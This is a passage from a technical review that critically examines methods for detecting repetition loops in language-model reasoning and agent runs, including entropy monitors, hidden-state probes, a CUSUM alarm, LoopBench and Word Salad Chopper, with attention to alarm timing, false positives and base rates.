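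These rates are weak evidence of how good the monitor is. Pipis and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduce looping even without a warning, so a fair test would also raise the temperature at random moments in other runs. The note's summary describes the early warning as reliable, but gives neither the share of loops detected in advance nor the false positive rate.

*TIDE* (2026) offers some independent support. It tested 17 models in simulated environments such as block puzzles, household tasks and an online shop, and counted a loop when an agent returned to an earlier state and then repeated the same cycle of actions. Action entropy was much lower on loop steps than on other steps, which *TIDE* attributes to overconfidence. But this comparison does not show that entropy falls before a loop begins.

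### The same fall can mean a loop or routine work

The invented values below show the problem with both rules. Each row gives the average entropy of one agent's output at each turn. The first agent begins a verbatim loop at turn 4 and escapes at turn 7. The second plans for three turns, makes three routine edits to a file, then starts planning again.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
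| Loop, then escape | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Planning, then routine edits | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.1, ERGO's rule raises no alarm during the loop in the first row, because entropy falls at turns 3 to 6. Entropy then rises by 0.26 at turn 7, which triggers the alarm just as the agent has recovered, so the rule would restart an agent that no longer needs help. If the agent never escaped the loop, the rule would never raise an alarm.

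A rule that flags a fall in entropy would detect the loop, but would also flag the routine edits. In both rows, every value from turns 4 to 6 is lower than every value from turns 1 to 3, so the Mann–Whitney count is 9 out of 9. A longer window does not help distinguish the two cases. With ten values on each side and the same complete separation, the probability of such a result by chance is 1 in 184,756, which is strong evidence that entropy has fallen but does not identify the cause.

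*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that most tokens in chains of thought have low entropy, often because they complete a word, a piece of code or a formula. In tool-using agents, *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a strong link between falling entropy and high-quality tool calls, and proposes rewarding such falls in training. A monitor that treated every fall in entropy as a warning would therefore sometimes interrupt an agent that was working well.

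Researchers also disagree about what token entropy measures. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies that treat high-entropy tokens as decision points and others that treat them as mere uncertainty. Decision points and uncertainty may both be present before a loop. In *Circular Reasoning*, entropy dropped towards zero at loop onset, but words that signal uncertainty, such as "But" and "Wait", were unusually common just before it. A rule triggered by rising entropy might therefore catch some loops shortly before they begin, if those words raised average entropy enough.

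How long the certainty lasts may be more informative than the direction of the change. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) measured the longest stretch of tokens with above-average log-probabilities. Across three experimental settings, with 40 responses in each, this stretch was 74 to 545 tokens long for correct answers and about 7,100 to 7,800 for incorrect ones, which the paper describes as typical of repetition loops. Because the paper compares correct and incorrect answers, the result doesn't show how well the length of the stretch identifies loops, and a short correct answer cannot contain a stretch of 7,000 tokens. A monitor that required such a long stretch would raise an alarm only after thousands of wasted tokens.

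### How late a falling-entropy alarm comes

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues measured this delay for repetition within a single response in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026). They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to sample ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, and stopped each response at 4,096 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the responses that reached this limit and marked where each loop began. Human reviewers checked all of these responses in the test set. The researchers defined loop onset as the first token of the first copy, so a search for repeated text can only detect a loop after its onset.

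One of their monitors averaged entropy over a window of recent tokens and raised an alarm when the average was low enough. The researchers chose the window length for early warning, using separate validation data, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses there would trigger an alarm. They compared the results with alarms raised at random under the same limit:

| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
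|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in the test set | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |
| Loops detected | 100% | 84% | 97% |
| False positive rate | 6.2% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| First alarm before onset | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Same, for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median delay after onset, in tokens | 536 | 964 | 496 |

(The percentages for alarms before onset, and the delays, cover only the loops that set off an alarm.)

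The monitor detected loops well but did not predict them. Its first alarm came before onset less often than a random alarm did, and usually came about 500 to 960 tokens after onset. De Negri and colleagues explain that the model becomes unusually certain only when it starts copying the previous cycle. The traces from Pipis and colleagues showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale, with certainty growing as the loop continued.

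The AUROCs are high despite this failure because AUROC doesn't measure when the alarm comes. Every response labelled as a loop had reached the 4,096-token limit, so a rule that raised an alarm at the limit, when it was too late to prevent the loop, had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models.

Hidden states gave earlier warnings. De Negri and colleagues trained a linear probe on one layer of each model and set its threshold in the same way. Its first alarm came before onset in 66% of loops for Apertus and 59% for Llama, with false positive rates of 5.6% and 5.4%. For Mistral the figure was only 26%, better than random, but most alarms were late. The advantage may be partly due to response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe that only detected long responses would have seemed to predict loops.

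These results are compatible with the early fall in entropy reported for terminal agents. De Negri and colleagues studied single responses of at most 4,096 tokens, whereas an agent may settle on a narrow range of commands over hundreds of turns before it repeats one exactly. Their results still show why the early fall needs the same kind of test, with a fixed false positive rate and random alarms for comparison.

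### RAGEN-2: when entropy stays level

Entropy can also stay level while reasoning gets worse. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied agents during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a higher reward. Some agents began to write the same generic reasoning for every task, which the paper calls template collapse. The wording still varied from one attempt to the next, so entropy stayed high.

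They separate the two kinds of variety with a standard identity from information theory:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the task and everything else the model is given, and $Z$ is the reasoning it writes. $H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning across all tasks. Entropy monitors estimate $H(Z \mid X)$, the variety among attempts at the same task. Their difference, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which task it came from.

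Suppose there are two equally common tasks and the model has four equally likely texts for each. If the texts for the two tasks are different, there are eight in all, so $H(Z) = \ln 8 \approx 2.08$ nats. The variety within each task is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and the mutual information is the remaining 0.69, or $\ln 2$, which is exactly enough to identify one task out of two. Now suppose the model uses the same four texts for both tasks. The variety within each task is still 1.39, so an entropy monitor would give the same reading, but the total is also 1.39 and the mutual information is zero.

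A real model can write too many different texts to list, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test. They take a batch of tasks and several pieces of reasoning for each. For every piece, they compute the probability the model assigns to the text given each task in the batch. The match is correct if the task that makes the text most probable is the one it was written for. Most matches are correct when reasoning depends on the task, but the success rate falls to chance (1 in 8 for a batch of eight tasks) when reasoning has become fully generic. A second version uses the size of the difference in probability instead of counting correct matches.

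In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on tasks including box-pushing puzzles, navigation, mathematics, web shopping and programming. During training, the matching score fell well before task performance did, while entropy remained high. Across runs with different training settings, one version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy was weakly associated with worse performance.

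In one experiment on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the researchers trained separate models on different quarters of the tasks. Two of those models had similar entropies, 2.02 and 1.87, but the first solved 21.1% of puzzles and the second only 11.0%. The first also had a higher mutual-information score, 0.95 compared with 0.73. However, the measure does not always track success. In other Sokoban runs, a model with a matching accuracy of 91% solved only 16% of puzzles, while one with 36% accuracy solved 45%.

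Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to tasks on which every attempt earns about the same reward, so the rewards can't be used to separate good reasoning from bad. The parts of training that keep the model close to its original version and encourage varied output still act the same way on every task. They can preserve entropy while the differences in the model's reasoning between tasks disappear. Training only on tasks with more varied rewards raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% in the main setting.

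Template collapse is a similarity between runs, each of which may still move forward, so it is not a loop. But it shows that varied wording and normal entropy don't guarantee useful reasoning, and a semantic loop could have both. The matching test would not reliably find such a loop either, because it measures whether the reasoning is about the task, regardless of progress. For example, a model that keeps restating that a parcel must arrive before noon, but never looks up a train, writes text that is easy to match to its task. The test also needs a batch of different tasks, so it cannot judge a run on its own.

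## Hidden states before a verbatim loop: the LoopBench experiments

De Negri and colleagues got some early warnings of loops by probing models that answer without a long chain of thought. *Circular Reasoning*, from January 2026, looks for warnings in reasoning models. Its researchers wrote problems that make models loop, compared hidden states inside and outside the loops, and used the difference to warn of loops.

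### Problems that make models loop

LoopBench is a set of 700 problems, 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds require long arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method, carried to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require the model to keep track of many steps or possibilities: the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, routes across a grid, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce from each other's statements. GPT-5 wrote the problems, and each prompt includes an instruction to show every step.

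LoopBench distinguishes two kinds of verbatim loop. In a numerical loop, the model repeats a block of digits until the copies add up to more than 500 tokens. In one example, gpt-oss-20B correctly calculated that the decimals of 1/193 repeat every 192 digits, but while writing them out it began repeating a block of 25. In a statement loop, the model repeats one or more whole sentences. The researchers chose the required number of repetitions by trial.

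The 500-token limit is meant to keep correct answers from being counted as loops, because no LoopBench problem is supposed to need more than 500 digits. However, at least one problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. That number is exactly 9,999², so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that wrote one token per zero would be counted as looping.

Some of the reasoning puzzles are faulty too. One path-planning problem asks for a route from a point whose coordinates add up to 0 to a point where they add up to 36. Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and the route must avoid every point in between whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Every route has to pass through a point where they add up to 3, so the puzzle has no solution. In a truth-teller puzzle, Qwen3-32B found two valid solutions. It wrote that there should be only one and that it must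 have made a mistake, then tried again and ended up repeating the same paragraph. Such problems are useful for provoking loops, but they make LoopBench a poor guide to how often models loop on ordinary tasks.

The table gives loop rates on LoopBench for some of the 32 model configurations tested. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and the API models ran on their providers' default settings.

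| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning, open | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | reasoning, open | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning, open | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning, open | 24.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | trained only to continue text | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | trained to follow instructions | 17.9% | 0.0% |
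| MiMo-V2-Flash | reasoning, API | 18.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning, API | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | reasoning, API | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Every type of model produced numerical loops, but statement loops occurred mainly in open reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each produced statement loops on only two of the 700 problems, and on none when their reasoning mode was off. These models are from 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones.

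Temperature had a large effect on looping. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model had statement loops on 45.1% of problems at temperature 0.1 and 2.1% at temperature 1, while its numerical loops fell less, from 30.4% to 12.9%. *Circular Reasoning* reports no clear link between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found one. Among the three models in DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen series, however, the statement-loop rate fell with size, from 44.9% to 36.0%.

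### What happens at loop onset

Entropy fell at loop onset in both kinds of loop. To see what happened inside the model, the researchers took a token that recurs in every cycle, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, and compared its hidden state in each cycle with its hidden state in the previous cycle. They measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and the distance between the two vectors. After several cycles, the similarity was close to 1 and the distance close to 0, whereas hidden states varied much more in normal reasoning. The paper calls this convergence "state collapse".

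The repeated text at least partly explains state collapse. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so when the last few hundred tokens are the same in two cycles, the hidden states should be similar. The collapse therefore shows that a loop is established, which a search for repeated text would also find.

To explain why loops persist, the paper looks at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Most of the attention went to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once a loop fills the recent text, the model is mostly drawing on copies of the same passage. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of loops in long documents. Deleting the repetitive tail from the stored values that a model reuses for earlier tokens lowered the loop rate by more than 90 percentage points. (Its benchmark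 is also called LoopBench but is unrelated to this one.) The *LoopGuard* detector combines the variety of the tokens, how well the text compresses and how long the model has been nearly certain. It doesn't use hidden states, and it acts only after a loop has begun.

Training data may also help loops persist. In one version of their graph task, Pipis and colleagues put loops into one in 1,000 training examples. That was enough to make the probability of returning to the start rise towards 1 as a loop continued.

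*Circular Reasoning* then trained three types of classifier to separate hidden states inside loops from normal ones. For statement loops, each example was the average hidden state of a sentence, and for numerical loops, it was the hidden state of a single token. On DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-8B, every classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.996. On ten other models, the lowest AUROC was 0.988.

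Near-perfect scores are unsurprising because the positive examples come from text that is already repeating. In such text, entropy is close to zero, the hidden states have collapsed, and a program that counts repeated sentences could find the loop. To give an early warning, a detector must use the sentences before the first repetition, which may look quite different from those inside the loop.

AUROC ignores the timing of alarms, and a further test by De Negri and colleagues shows how much that can hide. They took three probes with AUROCs of 0.998 or more and altered their scores in two ways that left the AUROC unchanged. When they shuffled the scores within each response, about 95% of first alarms came before onset. When they erased every score except the highest, only 1–2% did. (Neither altered version is a usable monitor.)

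The scores are also lower when the loops are not defined by repeated text. *Speculative Probing* (2026) used about 10,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3.5-Plus, in which GPT-5.4 had labelled loops that made no progress. Probes on four smaller models scored between 82.5% and 91.5% on a balanced test of 200 traces. Labelling errors by GPT-5.4 may explain some of the shortfall.

### Recurring clusters before repeated sentences

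The most interesting claim in *Circular Reasoning* concerns the period before onset, when the model seems to return to the same thoughts in different words. To find such returns, the researchers drew a reasoning graph, a method from Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*. It has four steps:

1. Split the trace into sentences.
2. Average the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of each sentence, which gives one vector per sentence.
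3. Sort the vectors into 200 clusters with K-means. This algorithm starts with 200 centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes.
4. Replace each sentence with the number of its cluster, and draw an arrow from each cluster to the next one visited.

A trace then becomes a list of numbers. These two lists are invented:

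| Trace | Clusters of nine successive sentences |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 12, 41, 7, 90, 33, 41, 58, 19, 7 |
| Approaching a loop | 41, 119, 90, 41, 119, 90, 41, 119, 90 |

In the second list, all six pairs of numbers three places apart match, even if no two sentences share wording. The autocorrelation test for repeated tokens would work equally well on these numbers.

In the plotted traces, the clusters began to recur in a regular pattern before any sentence repeated verbatim. This agrees with the AIME trace in which Pipis and colleagues saw a model re-explain the same fact before it began repeating one sentence. However, the evidence in both studies is limited to individual examples. *Circular Reasoning* plots only a few traces from each of its two main models and does not report how many loops show the clusters recurring first, or how much earlier they recur. The clusters also come from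 finished traces that include the loop, so a live monitor could not use them in the same form.

Healthy reasoning also revisits clusters. Minegishi and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, splitting traces at line breaks and using a layer near the end of the model. Not counting immediate repeats, the model returned to its most revisited cluster about five times on average, while the ordinary model it was built from seldom revisited any. Revisits were more common on harder problems, and Minegishi and colleagues consider them a strength of reasoning models. An alarm at every revisit would therefore flag good reasoning, so a monitor would have to look for a fixed cycle of clusters that repeats without making progress.

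Most sentences in the recurring clusters express doubt. One cluster from the 14-billion-parameter model includes "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem". Another includes "No valid pairs. Therefore, invalid." Sentences in a cluster often share words as well as a purpose, so it is unclear how far the clusters reflect meaning rather than wording.

Those shared words could give an early warning. The researchers compared 50 looping and 50 healthy traces, counting words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to appear where the model's next token is uncertain. These words were most common, and received the most attention, just before the repetition started. They were less common earlier in the same traces, inside the loop and in the healthy traces. The paper concludes that attention to these words drives the model into the loop, but the comparison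 only shows that the two occur together, and the model's inability to solve a problem might cause both.

Whatever the cause, signals other than hidden states also change early. A program can count "But" and "Wait" from the text alone, and an entropy monitor that looked for rises might also detect the change.

### The CUSUM alarm

The alarm in *Circular Reasoning* covers only statement loops, because long runs of repeated digits are sometimes correct. It uses the linear classifier trained on sentences inside and outside loops. For each new sentence $i$, it averages the last layer's hidden states into a vector $h_i$. The score is the classifier's weighted sum, $x_i = w \cdot h_i + b$, before it is mapped to the range from 0 to 1.

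A positive score means the sentence looks more like part of a loop than like normal reasoning. In the example the paper plots, the score rises sharply just before the repetition starts.

One high score may be noise, so the alarm adds up the scores using CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of measurements:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in healthy traces. The total $S_i$ rises when a sentence scores above that average and falls when it scores below, but never drops under zero. The alarm sounds when $S_i$ has stayed above a threshold for $p$ sentences in a row. The threshold is the highest total in healthy traces, $S_{\max}$, multiplied by a factor between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the model. The value of $p$ is between 3 and 5.

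Suppose healthy sentences score −2 on average, the highest healthy total was 2.0 and the factor is 1.2, so the threshold is 2.4. With $p = 3$, five sentences might give these results:

| Sentence | Score $x_i$ | $x_i - r$ | Total $S_i$ | Sentences in a row above 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2 |
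| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3: alarm |

The classifier alone would have called the first four sentences normal because their scores are negative, but the total had been rising since sentence 2 because those sentences were less normal than usual. If sentence 4 had scored −2.5, the total would have dropped to 2.0 and the count would have started again.

Setting $r$ to the healthy average makes long healthy traces more likely to set off the alarm. CUSUM normally uses a value between the averages before and after the change, so that the total tends to fall back to zero while the trace is healthy. With $r$ at the healthy average, the total fluctuates without this downward tendency. If the scores vary independently, the highest total grows roughly with the square root of the trace's length, so a healthy trace four times as long would reach a total about twice as high.

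The researchers tested the alarm on eight reasoning models, using greedy decoding and at least 50 looping and 50 healthy runs for each:

| Model | Loops detected before onset | False positive rate | Average lead in tokens | False positive rate if $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76% | 34% | 1,872 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76% | 28% | 1,865 | 40% |
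| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 1,306 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 | 52% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 1,751 | 48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 1,421 | 62% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72% | 26% | 1,456 | 58% |

The average lead times are long, equivalent to about 37 to 51 sentences, but they include only the loops that the alarm detected early. Some of those early detections may also be due to chance. If something unrelated to looping sets off the alarm in 28% of healthy runs, it probably does so in some looping runs too, and any such alarm before onset would count as a success. The paper doesn't compare the alarm with random alarms, so it doesn't show how many early detections were due to chance.

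These false positive rates are surprisingly high for a threshold set this way, although *Circular Reasoning* describes them as low. If $S_{\max}$ is the highest total across all 50 healthy calibration runs, a new healthy run of the same kind has about a 2% chance (1 in 51) of exceeding it. The alarm requires an even higher total, held for several sentences, yet it went off in 24–34% of healthy test runs. Either the test runs differed from the calibration runs, or the researchers calculated $S_{\max}$ differently.

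The samples are also small. With 50 healthy runs, a measured rate of 28% is compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 42%. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers excluded the classifier's training traces from the test.

Looping and healthy runs may also differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of the problem. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped at temperature 0 in 51% of responses to hard AIME problems and 13% of responses to easy ones. A classifier that only recognised a struggling model, or one of LoopBench's harder puzzle types, would therefore seem to predict loops. It might still be useful, but its false alarms would mostly occur on difficult problems, where a model most needs time to think.

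De Negri and colleagues found that such a signal can weaken on unfamiliar material. When they moved from the types of prompt used in training to programming and medical questions, the share of first alarms that came before onset fell from 59% to 20% for their Llama probe and from 26% to 12% for their Mistral probe. *Circular Reasoning* tested its alarm only on LoopBench. It also read only the last layer, whereas the probes that De Negri and colleagues trained on unmodified models gave the best early warning at a layer in the first half of each model. In one model, the probe on the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before onset as the probe on the worst, although the AUROC was above 0.96 on every layer.

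### The missing comparison with text and entropy

*Circular Reasoning* reports no test of an entropy detector or a text detector on the same runs, in either its main text or its appendices. It compares the full alarm only with the $p = 1$ version, which uses the same hidden states. The results therefore show that hidden states provide some early warning, but not that this warning is earlier or more reliable than one from signals that take less compute. The most obvious signal to compare is a count of "But" and "Wait", since the paper reports that these words are unusually frequent before onset.

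De Negri and colleagues ran text detectors alongside their probes, on models without long chains of thought. One detector measured what share of the phrases in a window of recent text had already occurred there. With about 5% false alarms, its first alarm came before onset in 30%, 36% and 20% of the loops it detected in the three models, only slightly more often than random alarms did. None of their text detectors counted words of doubt, and their entropy detector reacted only to low entropy. Neither paper tested counts of doubt words or rises in entropy, the two easily computed signals most likely to change before a reasoning model loops.

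*Circular Reasoning* compares early action with late action. The researchers first inserted an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" after a model had begun to loop, then repeated the experiment with the instruction inserted at the early alarm. Acting early raised the share of runs that finished reasoning within 4,000 further tokens by 2 to 8 percentage points in each of the eight models, for example from 68% to 72% for DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model. With 50 loops per model, that is one to four more finished runs for each. A run that finishes may still give a wrong answer, and the experiment did not measure the harm of stopping a run that would not have looped.

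Pipis and colleagues took the text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before its final loop on one AIME problem and gave it to the larger model QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B made substantial progress without looping, even under greedy decoding. When a detector predicts a loop, a system could therefore pass the trace to a stronger model instead of forcing an answer.

### How often an alarm would be right

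The test used equal numbers of looping and healthy runs, but real runs are not balanced in this way. For DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model, the alarm detects 76% of statement loops early and has a false positive rate of 28%. The calculation below applies these rates to 1,000 runs on LoopBench, where 37.1% of runs had statement loops, and to 1,000 runs on AIME 2025, where 6.7% did:

| | LoopBench | AIME 2025 |
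|---|---|---|
| Runs with statement loops | 371 | 67 |
| Correct early alarms (76%) | 282 | 51 |
| Other runs | 629 | 933 |
| False alarms (28%) | 176 | 261 |
| Share of these alarms that are correct | 62% | 16% |

On AIME, five in six alarms would interrupt a run that was not going to have a statement loop. Counting late alarms as correct would raise the shares of correct alarms to at most 68% and 20%.

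These figures are rough. The AIME rate comes from two loops in 30 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, which would put the share of correct alarms between about 2% and 43%. The loop rates come from sampling at temperature 0.6, but the researchers tested the alarm with greedy decoding, which produces more loops. At temperature 0.1, the closest setting to greedy decoding with published rates, the share of correct alarms would be 69% on LoopBench and 23% on AIME. On LoopBench, the "other runs" include some with numerical loops, and the paper does not report how often the alarm goes off in those.

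Loops can be much rarer than on AIME. In the three models that De Negri and colleagues studied, 3% to 11% of responses looped on the main set of prompts, and 0.2% to 1.1% looped on the programming and medical questions. If 1% of runs looped, fewer than 3% of this alarm's warnings would be correct. Even if loops were as common as on AIME, half the warnings would be correct only if the false positive rate fell from 28% to about 5% with no loss of early detection.

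## Word Salad Chopper: reading the hidden state at paragraph breaks

The alarm in *Circular Reasoning* is meant to go off before a loop begins. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) acts after a reasoning model has started repeating itself, deleting the repetition and letting the model continue from there. To detect the repetition, it reads one hidden state per paragraph, at the blank line that ends the paragraph.

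### How much of the reasoning was repetition

Xie and colleagues use "word salad" to mean verbatim repetition, repetition with slight variation, or an endless enumeration of cases. To measure it, they split each chain of thought into chunks at the blank lines and turned each chunk into a vector with a small embedding model. They counted a chunk as word salad if its vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with that of any earlier chunk.

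They tested three of DeepSeek's distilled models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, biology and chemistry. Word salad made up 63% of the tokens from the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 62% from the 7-billion Qwen model and 57% from the 8-billion Llama model. However, these figures are for temperature 0. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for these models to prevent endless repetition. At 0.6, the share of chunks that were word salad was much lower:

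| Model | GPQA-Diamond, temperature 0 | GPQA-Diamond, 0.6 | AIME 2025, temperature 0 | AIME 2025, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 87.7% | 42.4% | 77.5% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 72.7% | 25.3% | 52.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama 8B | 60.1% | 18.0% | 62.9% | 13.6% |

A minority of responses can account for most of the wasted tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses to GPQA-Diamond averaged 12,974 tokens at temperature 0 and 6,201 at 0.6. If the looping responses at temperature 0 ran to the 32,000-token limit and the others averaged 6,201 tokens, then about a quarter of the responses looped, and those contained about 65% of the tokens.

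Much of the word salad at temperature 0 is probably verbatim looping. On AIME problems, Pipis and colleagues found that 76%, 49% and 54% of these models' responses met their strict 30-token rule. These figures are similar to those in the table, although the table gives shares of chunks rather than responses.

Endless enumeration fits the definition less well. In one example, a model tried one value of $k$ after another in a maths problem until the system stopped it at chunk 318. Each chunk covered a new case, so the model may have been making slow progress.

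### How the chunks were labelled

To train a detector for each model, the researchers had it answer 1,000 competition-style questions in mathematics, science and logic. They labelled the results in four steps:

1. Split each chain of thought at its blank lines.
2. Mark a chunk if its cosine similarity to any of the previous 100 chunks is at least 0.99.
3. Find the first run of consecutive marked chunks. The start of this run is the "chopping point".
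4. Label every chunk before the chopping point as normal, and every chunk from there on as word salad, whether or not step 2 marked it.

The embedding model was all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It has about 22.7 million parameters and ignores text beyond 256 word pieces, according to *all MiniLM L6 v2*, a copy of its specifications posted by priyaganesh2050. Few chunks are that long. The 0.99 threshold matters more, because a paragraph that restates an idea in new words would usually fall below it. A semantic loop would rarely create a chopping point, so its chunks would count as word salad only if they came after a run of near-copies.

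Step 4 assumes that a model rarely escapes once it starts looping. This was largely true at temperature 0, where between 82% and 98% of the 7-billion-parameter model's chunks after the chopping point closely matched an earlier one, depending on the benchmark. At 0.6, the recommended temperature, the share was 77% on GSM8K, 43% on GPQA-Diamond, 22% on MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition problems) and 14% on AIME 2025. Much of the text after the chopping point was therefore new at that temperature, and some of it may have been useful.

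The labels also place every word-salad chunk after all the normal chunks in the same response. A classifier could therefore do fairly well by detecting any property that changes as a response gets longer, even one unrelated to repetition.

### Detecting, cutting and continuing

The detector is a linear classifier that reads the last layer's hidden state at each blank line, which is a vector of 3,584 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter model. Xie and colleagues chose the blank line because it is common in chains of thought and, unlike a word such as "Wait", has almost no meaning of its own that the classifier could use as a clue. The hidden state there can still carry information about the preceding text.

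*Speculative Probing* offers some support for using a single token's hidden state. On two Qwen3.5 models, a small neural network given only the last token's hidden state identified repetitive reasoning with 87.5% and 89.5% accuracy. More elaborate probes were at most two percentage points more accurate.

A chunk counts as positive if the classifier scores it above 0.5. The system cuts the text after two positive chunks in a row if they have at least 10 tokens each, or after five in a row if they are shorter. Requiring consecutive positives helps avoid cutting off a model that briefly repeats itself and moves on.

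In the published pseudocode, a long positive chunk resets the count of short ones, and vice versa. A loop that alternated between a long paragraph and "Wait, maybe I'm wrong" would therefore never trigger a cut, even if the classifier labelled every chunk correctly.

After the cut, the system appends the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem." The model then has up to 4,000 more tokens to finish, or 8,000 for the Qwen models on AIME. The classifier does not check this new text, and some of the continuations looped again.

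### Accuracy on new questions

The researchers tested each classifier on benchmarks it had not seen in training. The results for the 7-billion Qwen model were:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, temperature 0 | 92.7% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| AUROC, temperature 0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, temperature 0.6 | 91.4% | 88.1% | 78.0% | 93.8% |
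| AUROC, temperature 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The classifier transferred well to new questions, but these were in mathematics and science, which the training set also covered. The paper reports no tests on programming, conversation or agent tasks. A classifier trained for Qwen3-8B was less accurate, at 78% to 88% on the three mathematics benchmarks.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what share of the test chunks were word salad. On AIME at temperature 0.6, only 10.9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's chunks met the similarity rule. If the test used those labels, labelling every chunk normal would have been 89% accurate, compared with the classifier's 78%. AUROC doesn't depend on that share, and 0.80 is clearly better than guessing. The higher AUROCs are similar to those of the LoopBench classifiers, which also had to recognise text that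 was already repeating.

One example shows how late the classifier can recognize a loop. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly added 6,270 and 3,737 to get 10,007, but got 9,997 when it did the addition in parts, and kept returning to the discrepancy. It mentioned the wrong total at chunk 209 and again, in almost the same words, at chunk 255. The classifier scored both chunks below 0.0001. When the model repeated the wrong total at chunk 430, the score was 1.000. Xie and colleagues present this as evidence that the signal grows with repetition, but the higher-scoring chunk also comes later in the response.

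### Tokens saved and answers lost

The table shows how much shorter the responses became, with the change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points, in brackets:

| Model | MATH-500, temperature 0 | GPQA-Diamond, temperature 0 | MATH-500, 0.6 | GPQA-Diamond, 0.6 | AIME 2025, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48% (+0.4) | 57% (−1.0) | 9% (−1.2) | 27% (−0.5) | 17% (0.0) |
| Qwen 7B | 31% (−0.8) | 54% (−2.5) | 11% (−0.4) | 14% (0.0) | 20% (−1.7) |
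| Llama 8B | 34% (+1.2) | 39% (0.0) | 7% (+0.2) | 6% (0.0) | 4% (+0.4) |

The savings are large at temperature 0 and moderate at 0.6. Most changes in accuracy are small enough to be noise. The largest is a drop of 2.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, or five questions out of 198.

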